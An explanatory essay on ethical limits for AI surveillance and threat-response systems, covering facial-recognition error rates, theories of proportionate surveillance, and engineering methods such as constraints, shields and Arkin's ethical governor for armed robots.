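# Ethical constraints in AI for surveillance and threat response, and whose values they carry

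## What these systems do and where values enter them

A surveillance system collects information about people and sorts it to find particular persons, acts or risks. Threat response is what follows when such a system flags a possible danger, from a second look at a screen to a police stop or the use of force. Police forces, armies, shops, employers and households with a camera over the front door all run these systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of the sorting by matching faces, picking out objects and movements in video, and reading messages, at a volume no human staff could cover.

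Somebody has to decide what the software should look for, what level of confidence triggers an alarm, what the system may never do and how strong the response should be. The resulting instructions, labels, settings and limits make up the system's specification. Choices that look like plain engineering, such as a numerical setting or a deletion timer, can shift risk from one group of people to another, and whoever makes them acts on some view of whose risk matters more.

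### A station with cameras

At a hypothetical large railway station, police mount cameras above the concourse. About 100,000 faces pass each day, and software compares each one with a watchlist, the list of people the police have told it to look for. These arrangements follow the *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) of British Transport Police, the force that polices Britain's railways. The force began a trial under this policy in London in February 2026. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by late September the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces and no arrest had come directly from a match.

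The police at the invented station need an objective, meaning what they want the system to achieve or the score by which they grade it. Theirs is to find people wanted for serious offences. They also need constraints, which are limits on how the system may pursue the objective; one might be that it must erase the face of anyone not on the list. (A hard constraint holds however large the benefit of breaking it, whereas a penalty only counts as a cost, which a large enough benefit can outweigh.)

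Someone then has to decide who goes on the watchlist. British Transport Police includes people wanted by the courts, suspects in serious cases and people under certain court orders, such as those that restrict convicted sex offenders. When the trial began, it left missing people off, although a camera could in principle help to find them. Wrongly leaving out a missing person would harm someone vulnerable and their family. Wrongly adding someone affects more people, because each extra face on the list is one more that a stranger might resemble. The College of Policing's *Watchlist*, which guides forces in England and Wales, explains that children are harder for the software to recognise and to tell apart, so listing one child can cause false alerts on others.

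The same kind of camera can be used very differently. Under Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, officers run live face recognition at British ports, with watchlists that a different authority compiles for its own purposes.

### From camera to response

Data collection starts with where the camera is placed. The software typically needs 20 to 100 pixels between the eyes, and an ordinary two-megapixel camera can cover only three or four people walking side by side, so British Transport Police suggests looking for ways to funnel the crowd. The location of the funnel determines whose faces the system captures. The force tells its authorising officers to treat hospitals, places of worship, legal advice centres and polling stations as inherently sensitive, because being there can reveal something about a person. Collection burdens everyone who walks past, even if the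 software never makes an error. The force promises another route for people who would rather avoid the cameras, but this is less useful to a parent with a pram who is rushing to catch a train.

Next comes scoring. The software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features, and compares it with the templates of the faces on the list. Each comparison yields a similarity score. The score is a proxy: something measurable that stands in for what the police really want to know, which is whether this is the same person. Bad light, a hat or a downward glance can shift the score without changing who anybody is. (The watchlist works as a proxy too, since a place on it stands in for being dangerous, and some of the people on it are suspects whom no court has convicted.)

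Someone also chooses the software and the photographs. British Transport Police normally allows only custody photographs, but in an emergency a senior commander may add a still from security footage after weighing the urgency against the extra false matches a poor picture can cause. A bad judgment harms strangers who look like the blurred face in the still.

The system then raises an alert if the score is above a set level, called the alert threshold. British Transport Police says its threshold is 0.64. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used a threshold of 55 to summarise the performance of a different product in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Neither figure means much outside the product it belongs to. Lowering a system's threshold helps it find more of the listed people but also makes it flag more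 strangers, and raising it has the opposite effect. Flagging an innocent traveller takes up their time and harms their dignity, while missing a listed person may lead to much greater harm to a future victim. Police and engineers describe this trade-off with two rates.

The true-positive identification rate is the share of people on the list whom the system correctly identifies when they pass it. In an example from the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), ten people on the list walk past and the system raises a correct alert for nine, a rate of 90%. The false-positive identification rate is the share of people not on the list for whom the system returns a match, so one wrong alert for every 1,000 such people is a rate of 0.1%. The National Physical Laboratory uses this definition, but the College of Policing divides the false alerts by everyone who passes. At a station, where almost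 nobody is on the list, the two methods give nearly the same rate.

A more serious source of confusion is when false alerts are counted. British Transport Police counts them when the software issues them and again after an operator has discarded those that look wrong. Only the first count measures the software alone. Both rates also depend on the threshold and the length of the list, so they are hard to interpret without those details. As long as false positives are rare, a list ten times as long produces roughly ten times as many, according to the National Physical Laboratory's rule of thumb.

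To tell how many alerts will be right, we need those two rates and also the base rate, which is how common the target is among everyone the system checks. If ten of the station's 100,000 daily faces belong to people on the list, the base rate is one in 10,000. With so few people to find, a false-positive rate that sounds tiny can produce more wrong alerts than right ones.

British Transport Police tells users and vendors not to pursue the true-positive rate, which measures how well the system catches the people it is looking for, so hard that false alerts rise to inappropriate levels. In the terms above, this places a constraint on an objective, though "inappropriate" doesn't specify the limit. The force does offer a benchmark of a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most settings.

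When a score clears the threshold, the system issues an alert showing the face from the concourse beside the face from the watchlist, with some information on why the police want that person. The choice at this stage concerns staffing as much as software, because a list that is too long for the officers on duty will generate more alerts than they can handle, and people who need a careful check may not get one. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false alert may also log someone on the watchlist as present when they were elsewhere. Such an entry in a police record is serious for a man whose bail conditions forbid him to enter the station.

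Human review means a person checks the system's output before anyone acts on it. At the real stations, an operator looks first, and then an officer on the concourse makes the final decision. Both have to consider whether the lighting, the camera or something about the person's appearance could have caused an error. They have to decide quickly because the person is still walking. Whoever designs this step decides how much the reviewers see and how freely they may reject an alert. Reviewers expose strangers to police stops if they approve alerts too readily, and let wanted people go if they reject too many.

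The response is what the officer does after an alert. British Transport Police does not accept an alert as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. Officers may approach the person, ask questions and run further checks, and refusing to give a name is not in itself a crime. But if someone refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that waiting for the checks is impossible, the officer may use police powers first and must check as soon as possible afterwards. The rules therefore leave room for judgement at the point where a mistake does the most damage, nearly all of it to the person the officer has approached.

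Finally, someone decides what data to keep and for how long. At the real stations, the software deletes the template of an unmatched face at once. The watchlist and the biometric data from alerts are deleted within 24 hours, and ordinary footage within 31 days, with exceptions for such things as criminal investigations and complaints. Keeping data longer puts every traveller at risk of it being used in ways nobody mentioned when the cameras were installed, but deleting it quickly can also do harm, because a woman whom officers stopped by mistake may need the record to prove it. Stored results can also create a feedback loop if a later version of the software is trained on the alerts and arrests that an earlier version produced.

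### What a language model adds

The systems described so far look for a fixed list of targets. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text and often images and can then answer questions and carry out instructions, does not need one. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), the civil liberties analyst Jay Stanley describes how this changes video surveillance. Older software could detect only the narrow set of objects its makers had trained it to recognize. Newer models accept requests in everyday language, and Stanley's examples include a dog jumping on a couch, "if someone is behaving suspiciously" and "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". The makers of the older software chose its categories, but now anyone who can type a sentence can write part of the specification, and the model interprets a word such as "suspiciously" using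 what it learned in training.

*MoG-VLM* (2026), a research design for spotting unusual events in surveillance video, uses written instructions of this kind. Software first produces a written description of what the camera recorded. A language model then reads the description, without the pictures, and labels it normal or anomalous. Its instructions list the signs of an anomaly, including fighting, shoplifting, unattended bags, people who have fallen and need help, and "inappropriate running". The model has to work out which running is inappropriate, even at a railway station, where people run all day. A thief and a man having a heart attack would also get the same label, although one calls for a guard and the other for a paramedic. Unless someone separates these cases later, the label gives very little guidance on how to respond.

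A language model can also read conversations. Suppose the station had a chat assistant, and a passenger typed that he was going to kill his brother for missing the train. A watchlist would not help, so the model would have to weigh the message's tone and likely meaning. Somebody would have to decide beforehand whether the model may pass such messages to the police.

A watchlist match can be checked against a fact, because the traveller either is the listed person or is not, so the two identification rates have a clear meaning. Whether a system is wrong to flag someone as "suspicious" depends on how the word is defined, and two careful people may define it differently. The system also may not use the definition it is given. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) examines whether a system's scores follow the user's definition of abnormal, and argues that existing tests mostly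 reward a general ability to spot odd events.

### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about these systems often mix three questions. The first is what limits should apply to a system, for instance whether the station cameras should run on the day of a demonstration, when they might keep people away from a lawful protest. The second is whose values those limits express. Police officers, train companies, passengers and people on the watchlist would probably set different limits. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the current legal rules in England and Wales a "vast patchwork" and announces plans for a specific law, an independent watchdog and separate codes for police and businesses. The third question is what goes wrong when a system's instructions don't capture what their writers meant. For example, if a commander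 wants a safer station but grades the system on arrests, the watchlist may fill with people who are easy to find.

The complaint that the cameras keep picking out the wrong passengers can mean three different things. Someone who thinks the police should not scan crowds means that the system lacks a limit. A night-shift nurse may accept the scanning but want a say in its priorities, because the watchlist reflects what the police care about, perhaps shop theft, while she worries about assault on the last train. The inspector in charge may mean that she asked for violent offenders and a badly written database query returned everyone with an unpaid fine. Fixing the query would not satisfy the person who objects to scanning, and a public consultation on priorities would probably never have found the fault in the query.

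## When surveillance is proportionate

People who object to cameras that scan whole crowds often call them disproportionate, meaning that they do more harm than their purpose can justify. People made the same objection to surveillance long before face recognition. In 2008 the council in Poole, in the south of England, suspected a family of giving a false address to get into a popular school. Council staff followed the family for two weeks and noted which lights were on in the house and when. In *An Eye for an Eye*, the philosopher Kevin Macnish (2015) thinks the same surveillance would almost certainly have been proportionate if the council had had good reason to suspect a major terrorist plot.

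*Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) sets out the four steps English courts follow when reviewing an interference with private life. The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a right (legitimate aim). The measure must be rationally connected to that aim (roughly, effectiveness). There must be no less intrusive way to achieve it (necessity). Finally, the measure must strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests. This last step is proportionality in the strict sense, which is easy to confuse with the other three.

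Macnish uses an example to separate proportionality from necessity. A superstitious man is trying to kill a person who knows the attacker will stop if he hears "abracadabra" three times. Killing the attacker would be proportionate, since a life is at stake, but unnecessary. Practitioners are less careful with these terms. Some of the officials and lawyers Janjeva and colleagues interviewed used "necessity" to mean a pressing social need, while others used it to mean the lack of a gentler method.

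### Macnish: which benefits and harms count

Macnish bases his account on the ethics of war, particularly Thomas Hurka's work. Hurka points out that the Second World War revived the American economy, and that it would be wrong to weigh this revival against the millions of dead. Macnish similarly divides the benefits of surveillance into three kinds. Some can justify surveillance on their own, such as catching parents who cheat the school system. Contributing benefits, such as deterring other parents, add weight once a sufficient reason exists. Peripheral benefits, such as jobs for the people doing the watching or a voyeur's pleasure, never count. He admits that he knows no principle for telling contributing benefits from peripheral ones. He is also wary of counting the chance discovery of other crimes as a benefit, because anyone could then justify watching a burglar by adding the chance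 that he is also a terrorist.

Macnish counts every harm that people can reasonably foresee, however distant. He lists twelve, including privacy violations, stereotyping, loss of trust and chilling effects (people giving up lawful activities because someone may be watching). He doesn't weigh them all equally. Tapping a bomb-maker's phone harms her, but the harm weighs less because she has given the police good reason to suspect her. He uses intrusiveness as a rough measure of harm. Time cards at work intrude a little, cameras on the shop floor more, and cameras in the toilets far more.

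The benefits and harms of surveillance can't be weighed exactly, and in some cases nobody can say which are greater. Macnish leans towards treating surveillance in those cases as disproportionate, because its harms are real and avoidable. For him, it is therefore not enough for the benefits to just outweigh the harms. If the harms are absent or minimal, he thinks the question of proportionality doesn't arise.

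He also thinks surveillance can be disproportionately weak. Using only ordinary street cameras to watch a man suspected of planning to bomb a crowd would be too little, just as bugging a shoplifter's house would be too much. His main test case is Datong, a device reportedly used by London's Metropolitan Police that posed as a mobile phone network and could intercept calls. He finds it proportionate against terrorists about to attack, doubtful against rioters and clearly disproportionate against shoplifters. In reaching these verdicts, he weighs only the harm to the suspects. Harm to everyone else with a phone nearby falls under a separate rule, the doctrine of double effect, which permits harm to bystanders only as a side effect, never as an aim or a means, and only for a grave enough reason.

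Some critics distrust the comparison with war. One of them, Michael Collins, complains that Miller's approach keeps a "war footing" by focusing too much on the purposes for which agencies collect intelligence. Miller (2022) responds to him in *National Security Intelligence Ethics*. A milder objection is that surveillance rarely kills anyone. Macnish replies that criminal sentences must be proportionate too. If the harms are smaller, more modest benefits can outweigh them.

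### Thomsen: a plain balance, and doubts about needing it

Frej Klem Thomsen (2019), in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, drops most of this framework. He argues that an act of surveillance is proportional if and only if the good it brings about at least equals the bad. Everything of moral value counts, including the effort of watching, what the watchers do with the information and how people change their behaviour when they feel watched.

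Thomsen compares the results of surveillance with what would have happened without it. He imagines a city that installs cameras during a period of riots, after which crime falls moderately. But the public mood was already improving, and the cameras caused so much resentment that crime would have fallen faster without them. He also judges proportionality by actual rather than expected results. If the police watch a woman who behaves very suspiciously and she turns out to be innocent, in his view they acted disproportionately, though they deserve no blame. He says readers who prefer expected results may use those instead, and they are all a commander has when deciding whether to switch on the cameras.

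Thomsen then discusses Macnish's amendments, beginning with peripheral benefits. Economic gain may seem irrelevant to war only because it is always far too small to justify one. Suppose a country could justly intervene in either of two places but not both, and one intervention would also open trade routes that lift its own people out of poverty. The trade benefit seems to be a reason to choose that intervention, so economic gain has some weight.

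Counting every harm but only some benefits creates a deeper difficulty. Suppose surveillance would save a person's life, but the rescue counts as a peripheral benefit. The person's survival then gives no reason to watch, yet their death, if nobody watches, is a harm and does give a reason. Whether the same outcome matters therefore depends on which option one is assessing. Macnish could reply that nobody would call a life peripheral, but the same problem arises with the jobs he does exclude, since losing a job is a harm. Thomsen notes that one can deny that the voyeur's pleasure has any value, but he isn't sure one always should deny the value of such pleasure. A lonely grandmother whose children have cut her off may act wrongly if she secretly watches her grandchildren in the park once a month, but her joy seems to make some difference.

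Thomsen objects to Macnish's requirement that the benefits of surveillance clearly outweigh its harms. He argues that people can often put probabilities on uncertain benefits and harms, and that the benefits are as real as the harms, so always avoiding a possible net loss would be extremely cautious. He also argues that a harmless health monitor that a patient agrees to wear would fail Macnish's test because its benefits are uncertain. This second objection is largely mistaken, because Macnish limits his account to people who have not consented and sees no problem where there is no harm. The point about caution is harder to answer. However, in the version published in 2020, Thomsen claims only that Macnish has given no good reason for the requirement, not that he has refuted it himself.

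The lower limit is the hardest to defend. Ordinary people are watched to very different degrees, so any minimum above zero would mean that the authorities wrong those they watch least. Macnish's example of the bomb suspect doesn't require such a minimum. Watching him only through street cameras is wrong because of the danger to the crowd, whether or not he is entitled to closer surveillance.

Thomsen's last doubt is about the proportionality condition itself. In one example, police hunting a serial killer ask a court for hidden cameras and microphones in every public space in the city, although they have already narrowed the search to a handful of suspects whom they could follow. The plan may well be proportionate because lives are at stake, but the court should still refuse it, so proportionality is not enough. He also argues that proportionality adds nothing to a necessity test that compares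 the balance of good and bad across all the options. Doing nothing is one of those options, and any option better than doing nothing is already proportionate. He ends with a single "wide" condition that amounts to a well-built necessity test, and keeps simple proportionality as a quick first filter.

The argument works only if the list of options includes doing nothing. A police planner comparing three camera products has usually left that option out. The planner can then use a necessity test to pick the least harmful product, but would need a separate proportionality test to reject all three.

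### One station, two aims

Suppose the police at the station with 100,000 daily faces want either to find one missing child or to catch 1,000 known fare dodgers. The aim affects the harm of the search as well as the good it does. At a false alert rate of 0.1%, the list of fare dodgers would produce about 100 wrong alerts a day. A list with only the child's face would produce about one every ten days, or somewhat more because false matches are more common with children's faces.

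Macnish would surely accept finding the child as a sufficient reason to use the cameras. Fare dodging may justify ticket inspections, but it resembles his shoplifting example, and on his view the police could not justify the scheme by pointing out that a murderer might walk past. Thomsen would count catching a murderer as a benefit if the cameras really caught one. His wide condition would then compare the scheme with gates and inspectors, which recover fares without scanning anyone's face. The same condition limits the search for the child. The cameras are unnecessary if staff with a photograph and a loudspeaker announcement would find her as quickly, and there is no reason to keep them on once she is safe.

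The child's case is also hard to reconcile with Macnish's rule for bystanders. Apart from a possible abductor, nobody on the concourse has done anything to invite suspicion, so nearly all the harm falls on bystanders. But the software scans them on purpose, because it finds the person it is looking for by comparing every face, and that is hard to describe as a side effect. Macnish's best reply is that a scan followed by instant deletion is too slight a harm to matter. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Out of Proportion?*, examine a related distinction in government surveillance, taken from the war theorist Jeff McMahan, that depends on whether the person harmed is a threatener who is liable to that harm.

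*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) rejects weighing the benefits of face recognition against its harms, even when the benefit is finding missing children. It argues that the technology does its main damage by reducing a face to a proxy and identity to a measured distance, so better data and thresholds leave the damage in place. It adds that the people most subject to the technology are never the ones who decide on its use. Even if the first claim is true, the damage could still be weighed against the benefits as a very large harm. Refusing to weigh it means defending a hard constraint and explaining to a missing child's parents why it holds even in her case. The objection about who decides would stand even if the benefits outweighed the harms.

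### Harms spread over many people

Suppose the cameras run on the day of a demonstration, and 2,000 of the 10,000 people who meant to march stay at home. Each has lost one afternoon's protest, which looks like a small harm. In 2020, the Court of Appeal considered whether small harms add up in Ed Bridges's case against South Wales Police over live face recognition. The court considered the effect on him negligible. It said this was "not a question of simple multiplication", and held that the effect did not carry more weight because other people shared it.

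Janjeva and colleagues report the opposing view, that automated systems place whole groups under surveillance and that intrusions too small to notice individually can add up to a disproportionate one. They regard the question as open. The court ruled on one man's complaint about his own rights, so we can learn little from its ruling about whether the police treated the crowd well.

Thomsen's balance adds up harms and benefits, which creates a well-known problem. If every small harm counts, enough headaches can outweigh a life. Likewise, giving 100,000 travellers a faint sense of safety might justify doing something terrible to one of them. Hurka wanted to block that result, but Thomsen observes that excluding certain kinds of benefit won't do so, because the problem comes from summing small amounts of any kind.

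If surveillance keeps 2,000 people away from the protest and only 8,000 march, the protest is weaker. That is a loss to those who came and to anyone who might have listened to them. Both sides seem to be counting the wrong thing, because they disagree only about whether to add up the absentees' individual losses, and part of the harm falls on other people.

Thomsen's baseline creates another problem. He measures each act by the difference it makes, and an eleventh camera may keep away nobody beyond those the first ten already deter. Each new camera could therefore pass the proportionality test even if the network as a whole would not. The obvious fix is to assess the network as a single act. Janjeva and colleagues recommend something close to this, asking agencies to monitor the cumulative intrusion of connected systems over time.

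### Scores and checklists

SURVEILLE, a research project funded by the European Union from 2012 to 2015, tried to make the test usable by scoring it. Scheinin and Sorell (2015), in *Synthesis report from WP4, merging the ethics and law analysis*, describe the method. Lawyers calculate an intrusion score:

intrusion = importance of the right × depth of the intrusion × reliability of the assessment

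The first two factors take the value 1, 2 or 4, depending on how European courts have treated similar cases. Reliability is 1 where clear case law exists, ¾ where the legal team relies on its own consensus, and ½ for a layperson's opinion. The highest possible intrusion score is 16. A separate team scores the technology's usability out of 10, and a third team reviews ethical risks such as error and discrimination. A usability score of about 3 or less means that nobody has shown the measure to be necessary. An intrusion score of 16 rules the measure out whatever its benefits, and the lawyers may assign 16 directly if it touches the essential core of a right. Otherwise, the teams compare and discuss the two scores.

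SURVEILLE (2014) applied the method to 35 uses of surveillance in three invented scenarios. It judged 16 justified, three suspect, seven highly suspect and nine legally impermissible. Mass electronic surveillance did badly, with middling usability at best. In the terrorism scenario, the only methods SURVEILLE found justified were the two that used no technology.

Several verdicts depend on how the designers built the scale. They took the values 1, 2 and 4 from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, who wanted serious intrusions to count more than proportionally. With 1, 2 and 3 instead, the worst intrusion would score 9, and a technology with perfect usability would outscore it. Because of the reliability factor, an intrusion of moderate depth into a right of the highest importance scores 8 if the case law is clear and 6 if it isn't. A usability score of 7 is therefore too low in the first case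 but high enough in the second. A lack of precedent, which is normal for new technology, thus makes surveillance look more acceptable, whereas Macnish would have doubt count against it.

The scores also omit the importance of the aim. Alexy's original formula divides the interference with one principle by the importance of satisfying the other. SURVEILLE replaced that importance with usability, meaning how well a method works. A camera used to find children could therefore get the same score as one used to find fare dodgers, if both worked equally well. The seriousness of the crime has to be considered in the ethics review, where SURVEILLE's *D2.9 Consolidated survey of surveillance technologies* (2015) applies a presumption against taking moral risks unless the crime merits it. The usability score itself depends on yes-or-no decisions in ten categories, and the project needed a further report,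 SURVEILLE's *D3 9 Final Report of WP3* (2015), to help people decide between 1 and 0.

So the scores mostly record judgements. They are still useful, because two experts who disagree can see whether they differ over the importance of the right, the depth of the intrusion or the performance of the equipment. An unexplained verdict of "disproportionate" does not show these differences, and it may also conceal the influence of the expert's politics. Janjeva and colleagues cite a study in which legal experts' policy preferences appeared to affect what they judged proportionate.

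Their own framework, which they wrote at CETaS, the security research centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, covers the automated analysis of data that British police and intelligence agencies already hold. It consists of questions about six factors: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and timelines and resources. Users ask, for example, whether they could reduce the volume of data, whether the results will lead to more collection, and whether there is a limit to how much material staff can review. The framework gives no score. Several of the 14 people interviewed had warned against formulas, and one feared "false confidence" in the middle ground, where the details matter most.

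A checklist avoids false precision, but it doesn't set a point at which an agency should stop. An official could answer every question honestly and still approve the fare-dodging cameras, because the framework has no method for reaching a decision from the answers. One of its questions is whether intrusion stays constant, adds up or multiplies as a system goes from monitoring individuals to monitoring populations. The interviewees rarely or never mentioned such scaling effects.

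## How a moral limit is built into a system

Suppose the police have decided that, beyond a certain number of wrongful stops, the station's cameras do more harm than good. Engineers can build that decision into the software by putting a penalty on each wrongful stop or a limit on the total. They can also make the system unable to do a particular harm, for example by never storing a stranger's face. If the system is a language model, they can write the limit in ordinary sentences and train the model to follow it. Each of these methods can fail in different ways.

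### Penalties and constraints

Write B for the benefit of a plan and H for its harm. Nobody knows exactly what a plan will lead to, so designers work with expected values (written E), which are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. With a penalty, the system's task is to

maximise E[B] − λ × E[H]

where λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of harm. With a constraint, the task is to

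maximise E[B] subject to E[H] ≤ d

where d is the most harm the designers will accept.

Suppose the station's software can run in three modes. The police award points for finding wanted people and deduct five points for each wrongful stop.

| Mode | Benefit | Wrongful stops a week | Score with the penalty | Score if benefits double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 1 | 15 | 35 |
| Middle | 24 | 3 | 9 | 33 |
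| Aggressive | 40 | 6 | 10 | 50 |

At first the cautious mode scores highest. Then, after a month of high crime, the commander doubles the points for every wanted person found but leaves the penalty unchanged. The aggressive mode now scores highest, and wrongful stops rise from one a week to six. A constraint of at most three wrongful stops a week would have ruled out the aggressive mode however many points the commander added.

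The constraint also has a weakness. Harm below the bound does not count against a mode, so the system selects the middle mode, accepting two extra wrongful stops to gain four points. Under the penalty, it would not have made that trade. Designers who care about every wrongful stop can combine the two methods by penalizing each one and capping the total.

It might seem that a better choice of λ would make the constraint unnecessary. But if the police want the middle mode, no price will produce it. With the original benefits, the aggressive mode wins whenever λ is below 4 and the cautious mode wins whenever it is above 4. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same thing can happen in the smoother problems typical of machine learning. They also tried 20 penalty sizes on a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%,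 and none came within a percentage point of the target. They then let the price adjust itself during training, rising while the system broke the limit and falling when there was room to spare. This is called a Lagrangian method. It hit the target in 15 of 20 runs with an accuracy of 84%, against 74% for the closest fixed penalty that met the limit. (They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.)

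Their other complaint, which matters more to anyone who has to hold a police force to account, is that penalties are harder to inspect. An inspector can check whether a system has stayed below three wrongful stops a week, but a penalty of five points sets no level to check. An engineer who cuts the penalty to three can call the change routine tuning, even though in the table it would move the system from the cautious mode to the aggressive one. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit things people merely prefer, and that a system can meet a constraint on its training data but break it on new data. A limit that held in February may therefore fail in August, when half the people in the concourse are wearing sunglasses.

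Hard constraints can also conflict. Imagine that the station has two of them:

- Erase, within 24 hours, the image of anyone who is not on the watchlist.
- Keep, for 30 days, the image behind every police stop, in case the person complains.

A false alert leads officers to stop a woman who is not on the watchlist. One rule requires the software to erase her picture by the next day, and another requires it to keep the picture for a month. It cannot follow both, and switching it off doesn't help because the picture would still be stored. Mathematicians call such a problem infeasible. Ramirez and colleagues note that under a Lagrangian method, a multiplier (the weight given to violating a constraint) that never stops rising is often a sign that the system cannot satisfy that constraint. This warning is useful, but it doesn't settle which rule should give way. Someone has to write an exception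 or rank the two rules, preferably before the woman asks for her picture.

### Limits over a series of decisions

A surveillance system makes thousands of decisions, and the early ones affect what it can do later. If it sends every officer after weak matches at eight o'clock, nobody is free for a strong one at five past. Engineers describe this kind of problem as a Markov decision process. The designer lists the possible states (how crowded the concourse is, how many officers are free) and the possible actions (send an alert, drop it, ask for a second look). Each combination of state and action has a reward and a probability for each state that may come next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the designer looks for the one with the highest expected reward.

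*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a constrained Markov decision process as one in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, for instance one unit for a wrongful stop. The designer sets a bound on the average cost, which rules out every policy that exceeds it, and the system looks for the best of those that remain. In practice, software can't list all the policies, so it starts with one and improves it gradually. The method in the same work seeks improvements that do not violate the constraints "by too much", so the system may slightly exceed the bound during learning, even though the formal definition doesn't allow it.

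An average is also a weak kind of limit. A system that causes no wrongful stops for 99 days and 100 on the next has averaged one a day, and the bad day may be the day of a demonstration. Several stricter versions deal with this:

- A chance constraint, which *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies, caps the probability that total harm will exceed a budget. It controls how often the system goes over the budget but not by how much.
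- *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) limits the expected future harm after every sequence of events that could actually occur, so a quiet spring can't pay for a terrible summer.
- *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers constraints that must hold at every single step, which is probably what most people mean by "never".

A stricter limit is more likely to rule out every useful policy. For example, as long as face recognition makes mistakes and officers act on its alerts, the only way to guarantee that no alert leads to a wrongful stop is to send no alerts.

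### Shields

A system can sometimes be prevented from breaking a rule at any step. One way is to add a shield, a separate program that checks what the system is about to do and steps in if the action is unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built shields for software that learns by trial and error. Their simplest example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. To reduce wear on the valve, it must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

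The engineers first write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always" and "at the next step". A program turns the rules into a chart of safe and unsafe situations. The engineers then add a rough description of how the water can behave. The program combines the chart and the description into a game in which the controller chooses valve settings and an imaginary opponent chooses the worst flows the description allows. The program then finds every position from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does. When the real system runs, the shield allows only actions certain to lead to one of those positions.

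For the tank, this produces a rule that nobody wrote down, that the controller must not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres, so an alarm at 100 litres would come too late to prevent an overflow.

A shield can give the learning software a list of safe actions, or it can let the software choose and replace any unsafe choice. In the second arrangement the software may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training ends. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, a robot in a grid, a simulated car and a video game. The shielded systems did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all four. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Whoever builds a shield doesn't need to understand the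 learning software. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating that software as a black box and intervening only when a violation would otherwise be certain.

The main drawback, which Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The guarantee holds only where that model is accurate. If a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres a second, a rate the model doesn't allow for, the tank may overflow even though the shield is working as designed.

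At the station, a shield could enforce a rule against storing the template of an unmatched face, because the software can check whether it found a match. But if engineers gave the shield the two conflicting rules about the woman's picture, it would block every alert, because any alert could be wrong, and stopping an unlisted person would lead to a state where no action is safe. Blocking every alert is the correct solution to the problem as the engineers wrote it, and it would at least expose the conflict before an officer stopped anyone. A rule against stopping innocent people would be even harder to enforce, because no sensor can measure whether someone is innocent.

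### An ethical governor for armed robots

The same difficulty arises with weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It is part of the work in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which Park summarises in *Ronald C. Arkin*. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out.

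When the robot proposes to fire, the governor first turns sensor readings and maps into short statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It checks these against two sets of rules, one drawn from the laws of war and meant to be hard to change, the other containing the mission's rules of engagement. The governor blocks the attack if any rule prohibits it or if no rule requires it. If the attack passes both tests, the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to bystanders, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great given the target's importance.

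Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation. In one test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor stopped it from firing because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a large bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. It used both methods described above, protecting the hospital with a hard constraint and treating the risk to the people in the taxi only as part of a trade-off, with values that the researchers had invented for the test.

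The main objection is that a rule such as "do not fire on civilians" depends on whatever decides who is a civilian. The governor relies on a label from a classifier, and if the classifier mislabels a farmer holding a long-handled tool as a soldier with a rifle, the governor will apply every rule correctly and still let the robot kill him. Adding rules does not solve this. Arkin's design treats a soldier who surrenders or is wounded as a non-combatant, but the system still has to recognise surrender, perhaps from a drone at night. The simulations could not resolve this objection because they tested the governor's reasoning on targets that the robot had already identified.

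Arkin acknowledged that reliable identification was a major assumption, but thought it would eventually be achievable. In his design, the classifier must report how certain it is, and the robot may not fire if that certainty is below a level that commanders set before the mission. It can instead gather more information, for example by looking again from a different angle. A robot can often wait when a soldier could not, because the delay may put only a machine at risk. Arkin also accepted that robots would make mistakes, but argued that using them would save lives if they mistakenly killed civilians less often than soldiers do.

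The certainty rule helps only if the classifier is unsure when it is wrong. A classifier that is wrong about the farmer but 98% certain still passes the test. The comparison with soldiers is fair in principle, but it needs evidence from the same kinds of situation, which a simulation with invented weapon statistics does not provide. Identical robots may also share a fault, so one misleading shape could cause the same mistake in all of them, whereas soldiers tend to make more varied mistakes. The governor would still stop a robot from attacking a hospital if the hospital was mapped correctly and the robot had located itself correctly. Arkin told Robohub that he believed the framework could also work for robots outside war, and that his group was already using a version of it for health care.

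### Making the act impossible

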